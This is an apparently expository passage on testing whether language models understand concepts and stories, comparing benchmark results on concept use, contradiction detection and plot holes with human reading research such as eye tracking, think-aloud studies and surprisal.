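They conclude that a human test is valid for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do. They sometimes make the stronger claim that the test is valid only if this is so, but their definitions don't require that. Under those definitions, the test is valid as long as no misconception a model might have would let it pass, and it could happen to catch strange misconceptions too. Still, nobody can assume that a test written with human mistakes in mind will catch a model's mistakes, which is a more acute form of the problem of construct validity.

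To look for such cases, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly in about 211 of 224 cases (94.2 per cent). When a model defined a concept correctly, it also had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, generate an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

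The published failure rate for classifying is twice the share of wrong answers. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it so that guessing between two answers would give a rate of 1. The table shows both figures.

| Model | Classifying: published rate | Classifying: wrong answers | Generating: wrong answers | Editing: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24% | 23% | 29% |
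| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The models were therefore right on nearly three-quarters of the classification questions and three-fifths of the other tasks. That is much worse than you would expect from their definitions, but far from a complete inability to use the concepts.

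In a further test, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether its own text fitted. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30 per cent. The rate was about 2 per cent for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason step by step. A model with a stable misconception, such as that a haiku has a 5-8-5 pattern, would usually judge its own wrong examples to be right. Frequent contradictions point instead to conflicting ideas of the concept, or to slips.

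### Misunderstandings or slips?

One objection is that a definition is a weak keystone even for people, since some pupils memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with a simulation in which a model passed a concept only if it also classified several examples correctly. This longer test only modestly raised the share of passed concepts that the model understood. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time would do that only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), so a low share could reflect a few scattered errors.

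The tasks may also be hard for people. Many people who can explain a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one in correct iambic pentameter. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, such as offering words that plainly don't rhyme. Each example is convincing, but the examples don't show how often people would fail the same tasks. To measure that, researchers would have to ask people to define the 32 concepts and then do everything the models did. Some of the right answers were also a matter of judgement, such as the expert labels on the 40 online forum posts that the researchers used to test psychological biases.

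A model may also understand a concept but make a mistake when applying it. In the opening example of Mancoridis and colleagues' paper, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a line that broke it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme. They treat this combination as something no person would produce, but people do make mistakes in their writing that they recognise on rereading. A text model may also struggle to rhyme because it has never heard the words.

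The same problem affects their automatic test, in which a model answers a benchmark question, writes and answers related questions, and grades its own answers. The published rate of 0.62 is again double the actual rate, so the grades were wrong 31 per cent of the time. In one example, Claude wrote a question asking how two people were related if one's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but as the grader it did not agree with that answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound on misunderstanding because the grader may miss real errors, but this holds only if every disagreement comes from a misunderstanding rather than a slip.

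Careless errors don't explain all the failures. DeepSeek-R1 reasons step by step before answering, which should give it a chance to catch such errors, and it rarely contradicted itself about its own examples. Yet it failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks, as many as any other model.

People's errors are also a mixture of ones that persist on a second try and ones that disappear. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment in which 70 people answered simple reasoning questions and later retried the ones they had missed. It reports that their first and second answers were moderately consistent, and that the consistency varied with the type of question.

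An evaluator can use repetition in the same way with a model. Suppose it has defined a haiku correctly but written one with the wrong number of syllables. The evaluator can ask for more haiku in new conversations, and show the model its failed attempts:

| What happens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Most of the new poems are right, and the errors vary | Slips |
| Every poem follows the same wrong pattern, and the model accepts them | A misconception that the definition didn't reveal |
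| Most poems are wrong, but the model spots the errors | It knows the rule but has trouble following it while writing |
| The poems are wrong in different ways, and the model accepts them | It may be unable to count syllables, which both tasks require |

Asking the model to count the syllables in single words would test the last explanation.

The failure rates are also out of date, since all seven models have much stronger successors. But the argument about human tests depends only on whether models fail where people wouldn't, and recent models still do. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, the kinds of question that people found hardest tended to be the ones models did best on, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 categories. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and models did badly at counting objects, which people found easy. The pattern may be distorted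 because the question writers chose every question to make some model fail, but it doesn't support the assumption that models and people make the same mistakes.

An evaluator can also compare explaining with using when testing a model on a passage. After the model has read that wool dissolves in rain on Velm, the evaluator can ask it to state the rule in its own words, judge whether several new events obey the rule, write another event that does, and change the story as little as possible so that Ilo's sweater survives. Bringing the sweater indoors before noon or making it of cotton would work. Giving Ilo an umbrella to carry would not, because the sweater would still be on the line. A model that states the rule correctly but gives Ilo the umbrella has probably remembered the rule without working out what it means for the scene.

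## Planting contradictions in the text

A reader who understands a story should notice when it stops making sense. This is part of comprehension monitoring, which Zhao, Guo and colleagues define as a reader's ability to evaluate and regulate their own understanding of a text (*The Contributions of Language Skills and Comprehension Monitoring to Chinese Reading Comprehension*, 2021). Psychologists test it with the inconsistency paradigm, planting a contradiction in a text and checking whether the reader reacts.

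The best-known example comes from an experiment by Albrecht and O'Brien (1993). In one version of a story, Mary is a strict vegetarian, and a few sentences later she orders a cheeseburger and fries. In a second version, nothing about Mary conflicts with the order. Wassenburg, Beker and colleagues (2015), in *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative*, note that people usually take longer to read a sentence that contradicts earlier information. The cheeseburger sentence makes sense by itself and fits the sentences just before it, so a reader who slows down there must still have access to something from earlier in the story.

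### Reading time and explicit reports

Experimenters can also ask readers directly whether a text makes sense. Zhao and colleagues told Chinese first-graders about a girl who loves blue, wears it every day and likes everything to be purple. Children who said the story didn't make sense had to explain why, which made it harder to get credit by guessing. But as Kim and colleagues (2018) point out, asking about contradictions also alerts the child that there may be one. Measuring reading times or eye movements avoids this problem.

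Reading speed and children's own reports can give different results. In 1981, Harris and colleagues found that 8- and 11-year-olds both slowed down at a sentence that didn't fit the story's title, but the younger children were less likely to report a problem afterwards.

Adults miss many contradictions too. For *Validation of illustrated texts* (2026), Frick and Schüler had 180 adults judge whether each sentence of 20 short stories was consistent with what came before. In one story, two friends see men playing cards in a park, and one friend later wants to go back to the chess game. The participants caught only 57 per cent of the contradictions, even though they had seen an example beforehand. They wrongly objected to 4 to 5 per cent of the matching sentences in consistent stories. Singer and colleagues had earlier found that people missed nearly half of the contradictions in texts that did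 slow readers down.

Forgetting explains only some of these misses. At the end of their experiment, Frick and Schüler asked which game the men had been playing, and a similar question about each of the other stories. For contradictory stories without pictures, 78 per cent of the answers included the detail from the earlier sentence, but participants had objected to the later sentence only 56 per cent of the time. So in at least 22 per cent of cases, someone picked the earlier detail after not objecting to the contradiction, though some of those answers will have been lucky guesses.

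One explanation is that the mind automatically compares new information with related memories, and a mismatch slows reading without the reader noticing it. Another is that readers notice the mismatch but assume an innocent reason, such as a second group of men playing chess. A yes-or-no judgement can't distinguish these possibilities, which is a good reason to ask for an explanation, as Zhao and colleagues did.

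In *The Process and Product of Coherence Monitoring in Young Readers*, Currie, Francey and colleagues (2021) got a different result with 179 twelve-year-olds. The children slowed down at contradictions only in the texts they judged correctly, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the contradictions they failed to report. But they knew that some texts would contain contradictions, which may have changed how they read. The study also compared each contradictory sentence with the one before it rather than with the same sentence in a consistent story, so some of the difference in reading time could come from the sentences themselves.

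### Near and distant contradictions

To notice a contradiction, a reader needs to have the earlier information available and compare the new sentence with it. In *How do children deal with inconsistencies in text?* (2012), van der Schoot, Reijntjes and van Lieshout tested which of the two poor comprehenders have trouble with. They gave children aged 10 to 12 stories in which the conflicting sentences were close together or five to seven sentences apart. When the sentences are close together, the first is still in working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once.

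| Readers | Near contradiction | Distant contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Good comprehenders | Slowed down | Slowed down |
| Poor comprehenders | Slowed down | Did not slow down |

The poor comprehenders could evidently compare two sentences, since they noticed contradictions between sentences that were close together. Van der Schoot and colleagues conclude that these readers had probably not built the information about the character into their situation model, so they lost it once it left working memory. Or they may have stored the information but failed to reactivate it. Either explanation fits the finding by Cain and colleagues that poor comprehenders often couldn't recall the event an inference depended on.

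The children in Currie and colleagues' study reported distant contradictions about as often as near ones. In stories, those who had grown up speaking English reported 70 per cent of the near contradictions and 72 per cent of the distant ones. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the conflicting statements were at most five sentences apart and the researchers hadn't selected the children for poor comprehension.

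Wassenburg and colleagues examined whether the kind of contradiction matters. They gave 192 Dutch children aged 8 to 13 passages with contradictions about emotion, cause, time or space. In one passage, Steve studies hard for a test, gets an F and is very happy. In another, Wilma sits in the last row and turns round to see the answers of the friend behind her. The distant versions of the passages had four extra sentences between the conflicting statements. Nobody told the children to look for contradictions.

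| Kind of contradiction | Near | Distant |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Slowed down | Slowed down, but less |
| Cause | Slowed down | No clear effect |
| Time | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Space | No clear effect | No clear effect |

These ordinary pupils read words as well as expected for their grade and correctly answered 90 per cent of the simple questions about the passages. Failing to react to a contradiction about time or space is therefore not a sign of a comprehension deficit in a child of this age. Even the university-educated adults who checked the passages were worst at spotting contradictions about time. There were only eight passages for each kind of contradiction, so some of the differences may come from the particular passages. An evaluator needs to know how often people miss the same contradictions before calling a model's misses unusual.

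### The cheeseburger test for language models

A model's processing time says little about whether it found a sentence surprising. The closest substitute for reading time is surprisal, which measures how improbable the model finds a word in its context. It is the negative logarithm of the word's probability. Researchers often average it over the tokens of a sentence and convert the result into a perplexity:

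perplexity = e^(average surprisal per token)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) used this as one of several measures in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*. They took 18 pairs of stories from research on human readers and wrote seven more with help from the model Claude and advice from psychologists. The two stories in each pair differ only in an earlier passage, which conflicts with a later target sentence in one story but not in the other. The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All six assigned the target sentence a lower probability when it contradicted the story.

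The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect from a model's internal activations whether it was processing the consistent or the contradictory version of a story. The activations came from either the end of the target sentence or the end of the story. Finally, each model rated the stories' coherence from 1 to 7, with 30 variations of the prompt per story.

| Model | Probe accuracy at the target sentence | Probe accuracy at the end | Rating, consistent stories | Rating, contradictory stories |
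|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.96 | 0.82 | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 6.17 | 5.00 |

The probes were at least 80 per cent accurate at the contradiction, where guessing would give 50 per cent. By the end of the story they were much less accurate, especially for the smaller models. The ratings separated the two versions poorly. Llama 3.1 70B did best. De Langis and colleagues report a gap of 1.66 points for it, although its two average ratings differ by 1.86. Asking a true-or-false question about whether the story was coherent didn't help. The last two models in the table reason step by step before answering, but this didn't reliably help either, and they sometimes flagged harmless details.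 Qwen3 8B, for example, flagged as odd that a character exercised before and after his walks.

This looks like the human pattern of slowing down at a contradiction without reporting it. The weaker probe results at the end suggest the models may not have retained the contradiction. But a model can use information stored at earlier tokens, which a probe at the last token might miss. The probes may also have responded to unexpected events in general, including coherent ones.

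The ratings may not reliably show whether a model noticed the contradiction. A reader who noticed it might still reasonably give a long story with one contradiction a 6 for overall coherence. De Langis and colleagues compared the models with people only on reading times, so their results don't show how people would rate these stories. Asking a model to identify the contradiction would be a better test.

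### Traits and settings

Fifteen of the 25 contradictions involved a character's trait, like Mary's vegetarianism. The other ten involved a setting, as when Tim puts on old faded jeans for a formal restaurant. De Langis and colleagues report that the models were more sensitive to contradictions involving settings. They suggest that models rely more on general knowledge, such as what people wear to formal restaurants, than on the story's details about a character.

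The perplexity evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the target sentences in the setting stories were harder to predict even without a contradiction. These are the averages for Qwen2.5 72B on the original 18 pairs:

| Contradiction | Perplexity when consistent | Perplexity when contradictory | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 6.1 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Setting | 14.5 | 27.6 | 13.1 | 1.9 |

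The absolute increase is larger for settings and the proportional increase is larger for traits, although the proportional increase was larger for settings in four of the six models and for traits in two. The probes also generally did better on settings, but they were trained on only 10 pairs of one kind and 15 of the other.

De Langis and colleagues also say that people show no such difference, since people read the target sentences in about the same time in both kinds of story, 1.97 seconds for settings and 1.91 for traits. These times don't show whether contradictions slowed people equally in both. The researchers didn't test that because they had too little data.

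Psychologists study a similar distinction. In *Validation*, van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek measured reading times for texts that conflicted either with an earlier passage or with what readers already knew. To test models, an evaluator could use an invented setting, as de Langis and colleagues suggest. For example, a story set on Velm could state that wool dissolves in rain, then later describe someone walking home dry through a storm in a wool coat. A model couldn't detect that contradiction from ordinary knowledge.

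All six models are much weaker than today's leading ones, so their scores are poor evidence about what current models can do. The paired stories are still useful, but measuring perplexity and using probes require access to a model's probabilities and activations, which companies often don't provide.

### Finding plot holes

Asking a model to locate a contradiction needs no such access. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a benchmark of this kind from short stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and historical fiction. They concentrated on continuity errors, which they define in terms of the statements that are true in a story. If F is the set of those statements and *s* is one of them, *s* is a continuity error when

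F without *s* implies not-*s*

So Mary's order is an error if the rest of the story implies that she wouldn't order a cheeseburger. To draw that conclusion, readers may also use common knowledge, such as the fact that cheeseburgers contain meat.

To create such errors, the researchers had a language model divide each story into three acts and pick a fact from the first. The model then rewrote the whole story as if that fact were false. Joining the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts produced a story that contradicted itself. People checked about 300 of these stories and accepted 207. The researchers combined those with 207 unaltered stories.

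A model first had to say whether a story contained an error. For full credit on a flawed story, it also had to identify a sentence that introduced the error and a sentence that the error contradicted. Nine undergraduates studying English did the same task on 50 stories. The last two columns give the results for 200 longer stories, which averaged about 2,700 words instead of 731.

| Reader | Short stories, yes or no | Short stories, full score | Longer stories, yes or no | Longer stories, full score |
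|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| o1, medium reasoning effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Undergraduates | 0.76 | 0.68 | Not tested | Not tested |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as the undergraduates on short stories. On longer ones, it did slightly better on the yes-or-no question than a strategy of always answering "no error", but its full score was well below that strategy's. People mostly missed details, while the models more often reported errors where there were none. For instance, they flagged a character's bluff as a contradiction, or magic in a fairy tale as an error. These models are old, and current ones may do far better.

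A simple program that checked every pair of sentences for a contradiction got a full score of only 0.04, so the task takes more than matching opposite statements. Sentences that conflict in isolation are often compatible in a story, because characters move, change their minds and lie.

The comparison stories are a weak control because only the flawed stories contained passages rewritten by a language model. In some cases, a change of style could have revealed which stories were flawed. Stories that the language model had rewritten throughout, without adding a contradiction, would be a better control. A model being tested might also have memorized the original of a famous fairy tale and detected the change that way.

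### Contradictions in stories that models write

Models also create contradictions. Sclar and colleagues asked several models to summarise fairy tales or retell them in a modern setting, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second check of its findings, to look for errors. It flagged 31 per cent of the original stories used for summaries and at least 45 per cent of the summaries. It flagged 14 per cent of the originals used for modern retellings and between 27 and 53 per cent of the retellings. In one original, a dragon sleeps for a year until his brothers wake him, then chases the prince. The summary left out the waking, so the dragon chased the prince while asleep. The detector was far from perfect, so many individual flags may be wrong, but the comparison with the originals suggests that the models added contradictions.

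In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for much longer texts, stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They then had another model, o4-mini, search the stories for contradictions and quote the conflicting passages.

| Model | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Contradictions per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.11 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
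| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 | 0.09 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Counting errors per story would favour models that ignore the requested length.

Most contradictions concerned factual details or the timeline. On average, contradictions about geography were 31 per cent of the story's length away from the fact they contradicted, and contradictions about dates and times were 30 per cent away. Sudden changes in narrative perspective were only 5 per cent away. A test that compares only neighbouring passages would therefore miss many of the errors that models make.

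The true rates are probably higher. To check the detector, Li and colleagues had a model plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The detector found 55 per cent of them, and 88 per cent of its reports were correct. If it does equally well on errors that arise naturally, the number of real errors is

reported errors × 0.88 / 0.55 = 1.6 × reported errors

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that would be about 0.6 per story instead of 0.37. Two professional novelists found only 17 per cent of the planted errors, but their result is a poor measure of human ability. They were paid a dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days, so they may have read hastily. Some of the planted errors may also have been too slight to count as contradictions.

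A contradiction in a model's story doesn't prove that the model misunderstood its own text, either. It may be a slip, as with a badly formed haiku. An evaluator can check by giving the story back to the model in a new conversation and asking whether the story contradicts itself.

### Building a test

An evaluator can combine the best features of these studies. Suppose a story describes a mountain hut where Ana waits for a storm to pass. It has two possible early sentences and two possible later ones:

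| Early sentence | Later sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The hut had one small window. | Ana watched the snow through the hut's window. | Consistent |
| The hut had no windows. | Ana watched the snow through the hut's window. | Contradiction |
| The hut had no windows. | With no window to look through, Ana opened the door to check the snow. | Consistent |
| The hut had one small window. | With no window to look through, Ana opened the door to check the snow. | Contradiction |

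Every sentence appears equally often in consistent and contradictory stories, so neither the style nor the plausibility of a single sentence reveals whether the story contradicts itself. The rest of the story should rule out innocent explanations, such as Ana moving to another hut. De Langis and colleagues note that people react less to a contradiction when other information explains it away, though they still react somewhat.

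The evaluator puts unrelated text between the two sentences in the distant condition and puts the same text before both in the near condition, so the length stays constant. Length can affect the result, because Wassenburg and colleagues' distant passages were longer than their near ones, and the children read the target sentences faster in the longer passages. Four extra sentences are enough separation to test a child, but testing a model may take thousands of words.

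Each story then needs two separate conversations. In the first, the evaluator tests whether the model notices the contradiction unprompted by setting an ordinary task, such as describing the hut for someone building it as a stage set. The builder needs to know about the window, so a careful reader has a reason to mention the contradiction. A model asked only for a plot summary might notice it but leave it out as unimportant.

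The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) uses a related method to test whether models notice tampering with their own output. It replaces a word throughout a model's unfinished reply with an unrelated one and lets the model continue. Judges separately record whether the reply remarks on the odd word, whether it says that someone swapped the word, whether it still answers the question correctly, and whether it becomes incoherent. Separate scores would also suit the hut story, since a model can give the builder a sensible description without mentioning that the story contradicts itself.

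In the second conversation, the evaluator asks whether the story contains a contradiction. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) also prompts the model for the lines that introduce the error and the earlier lines they contradict. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) likewise makes finding the evidence part of the task. Without this requirement, a model could get credit for a correct "yes" based on a contradiction that doesn't exist.

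### Hits and false alarms

Suppose two models each read 200 stories with near contradictions, 200 with distant ones and 200 consistent stories of the same length:

| Stories reported as contradictory | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Near contradictions | 180 (90%) | 190 (95%) |
| Distant contradictions | 120 (60%) | 170 (85%) |
| Consistent stories | 20 (10%) | 110 (55%) |

The first two rows give the hit rates and the last gives the false-alarm rate. Model B has more hits at both distances, but it also objects to more than half of the consistent stories. The measure d′, which Royer and colleagues used for sentence verification, takes this into account. Here it is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate):

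Model A, near: 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56

Model A, distant: 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53

Model B, near: 1.64 − 0.13 = 1.51

Model B, distant: 1.04 − 0.13 = 0.91

Model A is better at telling contradictory stories from consistent ones at both distances, while Model B is mainly more likely to report a contradiction whether or not there is one. Checking the lines each model quoted might widen the difference. If Model A quoted the right two sentences for 100 of its 120 distant hits and Model B for 70 of its 170, Model A would have found 50 per cent of the distant contradictions and Model B 35 per cent.

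The same calculation helps to interpret results from children. In Currie and colleagues' study, one factual text stated that monarch butterflies flap their wings more slowly than any other butterfly, and then that they flap them more quickly. Children who had grown up speaking English reported 70 per cent of the near contradictions in stories but only 41 per cent in factual texts. False alarms were about equally common, at 9 and 10 per cent, so d′ was about 1.9 for stories and 1.1 for factual texts. The children were therefore worse at detecting contradictions in factual texts, not just more reluctant to report them. A model that does well on stories should also be tested on factual texts.

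A model that misses distant contradictions but catches near ones may do so for a different reason than poor comprehenders do, because the early sentence is still in the model's input. To test whether the model can still use that sentence, an evaluator can stop the story just before the contradicting sentence and ask whether the hut has a window.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| It misses the distant contradiction and gives the wrong answer about the window | It didn't keep track of the information or couldn't find it |
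| It misses the distant contradiction but answers correctly about the window | It can find the information when asked but didn't compare it with the later sentence |
| It finds the contradiction when asked but doesn't mention it to the set builder | It doesn't check unprompted, or noticed and didn't say so |
| It reports consistent stories about as often as contradictory ones | It can't tell them apart, whatever its hit rate |

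A high score on the hut story might come from matching "no windows" with "window". A harder version would replace the first sentence with one saying that snow had buried the hut up to its chimney. A reader would then have to picture the hut to realize that Ana could hardly watch anything through the window.

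## Observing the reader during reading

Kraal, Koornneef and colleagues (2017) point out in *Processing of expository and narrative texts by low- and high-comprehending children* that a child answering a question about a story has to remember what they understood while reading and find the relevant part of it. The child may answer wrongly because they have forgotten, or correctly by guessing. The question can also prompt an inference the child hadn't made while reading, as the direct questions about Gan did. Researchers who want to separate these possibilities observe children as they read.

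### Following the eyes

A reader's eyes rest on a word for a fraction of a second, then jump to another. An eye tracker is a camera that records where the eyes rest and for how long. Suppose a child has read about a turtle and then reaches the word "reptile". The child's eyes rest on "reptile" for 250 milliseconds and then for another 150. They jump back to "turtle" for 300 milliseconds, return to "reptile" for 200 and move on.

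| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass time | Time on the word before the eyes first leave it | 250 + 150 = 400 ms |
| Regression | A jump back to earlier text | One, to "turtle" |
| Go-past time | All the time between reaching the word and moving past it | 400 + 300 + 200 = 900 ms |
| Total reading time | All the time on the word itself | 400 + 200 = 600 ms |

Researchers usually treat first-pass time as a sign of how hard a word is to recognise, and later measures as signs of how hard the word is to connect with the rest of the text.

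Joseph, Wonnacott and Nation (2021), in *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading*, tracked the eyes of children aged 8 to 13. In the first experiment, 46 children read 24 short passages. In one passage, children at an aquarium watch a turtle, and then "the small turtle", "the small reptile" or "the small mammal" jumps out of the tank. A reader has to infer that the reptile is the turtle, and should notice that a turtle isn't a mammal.

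In the second experiment, 53 children read passages that required a wider inference. Mr Jones looks up at dark grey clouds and puts up his umbrella. One version had already stated that it was going to rain, and another left the reader to infer it. In a third version, he puts on a sunhat instead. These are the average times on the key word:

| Key word | First-pass time | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|
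| "Turtle", repeated | 345 ms | 551 ms |
| "Reptile" | 439 ms | 746 ms |
| "Mammal" | 434 ms | 777 ms |
| "Umbrella", rain stated | 462 ms | 747 ms |
| "Umbrella", rain not stated | 468 ms | 740 ms |
| "Sunhat" | 466 ms | 848 ms |

The children spent longer on "reptile" than on a repeated "turtle". Some of that difference may arise because a repeated word is easier to read. But the gap doubled once rereading was included, and Joseph and colleagues take this as good evidence that the children were working out what "reptile" referred to.

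The extra 31 milliseconds on "mammal" could easily be due to chance, so these figures aren't evidence that the children noticed the error. They may have missed it, or reacted later in the passage, where the researchers weren't measuring. Some may not have been sure what a mammal is.

"Sunhat" disrupted reading, but only on later visits to the word. The children returned to it more often than to "umbrella" when the passage did not state that it would rain. When the passage did state this, they returned to "umbrella" just as often, although the word fit the passage. A regression can therefore mean either that the reader has found a problem or that the reader is connecting two pieces of information.

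Joseph and colleagues had hoped to compare good and poor comprehenders but couldn't recruit enough children, and they didn't fix their analysis in advance. They doubt the earlier finding by van der Schoot and colleagues that poor comprehenders slow down only at nearby contradictions. Most of those earlier results were significant when averaged over children but not when averaged over stories, so a few of the stories may account for them.

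Better evidence that eye movements reflect language ability comes from an experiment with 52 ten-year-olds that Joseph and colleagues review. The children read that Linda wore her best outfit to a wedding, and the next sentence referred to "the colorful plant" instead of "the colorful dress". They looked longer at "plant" on the first pass, and the effect was larger in children with stronger language skills.

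### Thinking aloud

Eye movements show where a reader has trouble but not what the trouble is. In a think-aloud study, readers say what they are thinking as they go through a text, and researchers sort the statements into categories. Kraal and colleagues had 87 Dutch second-graders read two stories and two factual texts from cards with one sentence each, and speak after every card. The passage about Priya's kite can illustrate the main categories. After reading that the toy lay on the sand all afternoon, a child might respond in any of these ways:

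| Category | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Restating the sentence | "The toy was on the sand." |
| Explaining it from earlier text | "That's the kite she brought." |
| Valid inference from knowledge | "There can't have been any wind." |
| Invalid inference from knowledge | "Her brother must have broken it." |
| Comment | "I like the beach." |
| Question | "Why didn't she fly it?" |

The researchers also recorded silences of three seconds or more and had a category for everything else. Sorting the responses takes judgement, and three people who independently coded 15 per cent of the transcripts agreed only 66 per cent of the time.

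All the children read words at an average level or better, but 30 had below-average comprehension and 57 were in the top quarter for comprehension. The two groups responded in much the same ways, except that the weaker comprehenders made more invalid inferences about the factual texts.

The differences within the weaker group were larger. Nine of the 30 were "paraphrasers", who mostly restated each sentence. The other 21 were "elaborators", who more often explained the text or added to it from their own knowledge. Earlier studies had found the same two types and suggested that paraphrasers fail because they make too few connections, while elaborators fail because they bring in knowledge that doesn't fit the text.

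The paraphrasers come closer to the profile of fluent reading without comprehension. They read words better than the elaborators but had smaller vocabularies and weaker verbal working memory. They answered 57 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the elaborators. The two groups differed most clearly on gap-filling questions about factual texts.

Paraphrasing isn't itself a sign of poor comprehension, though. The good comprehenders also divided into 27 paraphrasers and 30 elaborators, and the two groups did equally well on the questions. A child who restates a sentence aloud may have made many inferences without mentioning them.

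Kraal and colleagues found the types by cluster analysis, which groups children with similar patterns of response. This method can divide a sample into groups even if the children differ only in degree, so the two types may be the ends of a continuum. The types may also change with age. *Validating a Reading Comprehension Assessment for College Students* describes a test with wrong options designed to attract paraphrasers. Students who paraphrased more while thinking aloud chose those options less often, the opposite of what the designers expected.

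The distinction between elaborators and paraphrasers still has some practical support. Kraal and colleagues cite research in which elaborators gained most from "why" questions during reading, which directed them to the important information in the text, while paraphrasers gained most from being asked how a sentence connected with an earlier part.

### What people can report about their own thinking

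*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out a theory of which verbal reports to trust. People can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, but little about steps that have become automatic through practice. When an experimenter asks why they did something, they may have to infer an answer because they never attended to the cause. Ericsson and Simon cite work by Nisbett and Wilson in which people explaining their own behaviour were no better than observers at identifying what had influenced it.

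Skilled readers recognise words and make simple inferences largely automatically, so a reader's silence about the kite is weak evidence that they failed to connect it with "the toy".

Thinking aloud can also change the thinking. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) call a report reactive if speaking alters the mental process, and nonveridical if it leaves out thoughts or includes ones that didn't occur. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem and compared their accuracy when working silently and when thinking aloud.

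| Task | Effect of thinking aloud on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding three three-digit numbers mentally | 14 points lower |
| Choosing the better of two gambles | 20 points higher |
| Solving anagrams | No reliable change |
| Completing visual patterns | No reliable change |

Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for the drop on the addition task, because speaking competes with holding numbers in memory, but it doesn't predict the gain on gambles. Only six students did each task in each condition, so the effect sizes are uncertain, but the result supports Russo and colleagues' advice to test for reactivity rather than rely on theory. Compared with reports given during the task, reports given after each problem showed substantial forgetting or invention on all four tasks.

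Reading one sentence at a time and talking after each one is also unlike ordinary reading, and Kraal and colleagues accept that it may have affected their results. A study of comprehension needs a comparison group that reads the same texts silently and answers the same questions.

### Surprisal and reading time

A language model has no eye movements to track, so researchers use surprisal in place of reading time, as they did in the test with the cheeseburger story. The practice draws on surprisal theory, which holds that the time a word takes to process rises in proportion to its surprisal.

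Halving a word's probability always adds the same amount of surprisal, one bit in base 2, because surprisal is a logarithm. A fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.25 should therefore slow a reader as much as a fall from 0.002 to 0.001. Cloze tests can't check this for improbable words, because almost nobody supplies them, but a language model assigns every word a probability.

The theory does well on ordinary text. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites studies in which surprisal predicted reading times in eleven languages and the relation was linear across more than 2.2 million English measurements.

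For years, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, describe how this reversed from about 2022, as models became better than people at predicting the next word. They give two main reasons:

- **Long-term memory:** A child has met at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A large model can predict that a sentence about Elvis Presley's birthplace will end with "Tupelo", which many readers can't.
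- **Short-term memory:** When a passage appears twice in a text, a model may give each repeated word a probability close to 1. People speed up on the second occurrence, but by less than they would if they remembered it word for word.

These reasons may not be the whole explanation. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) notes that larger models also overestimate reading times for function words such as "of" and "the", which superior knowledge doesn't obviously explain.

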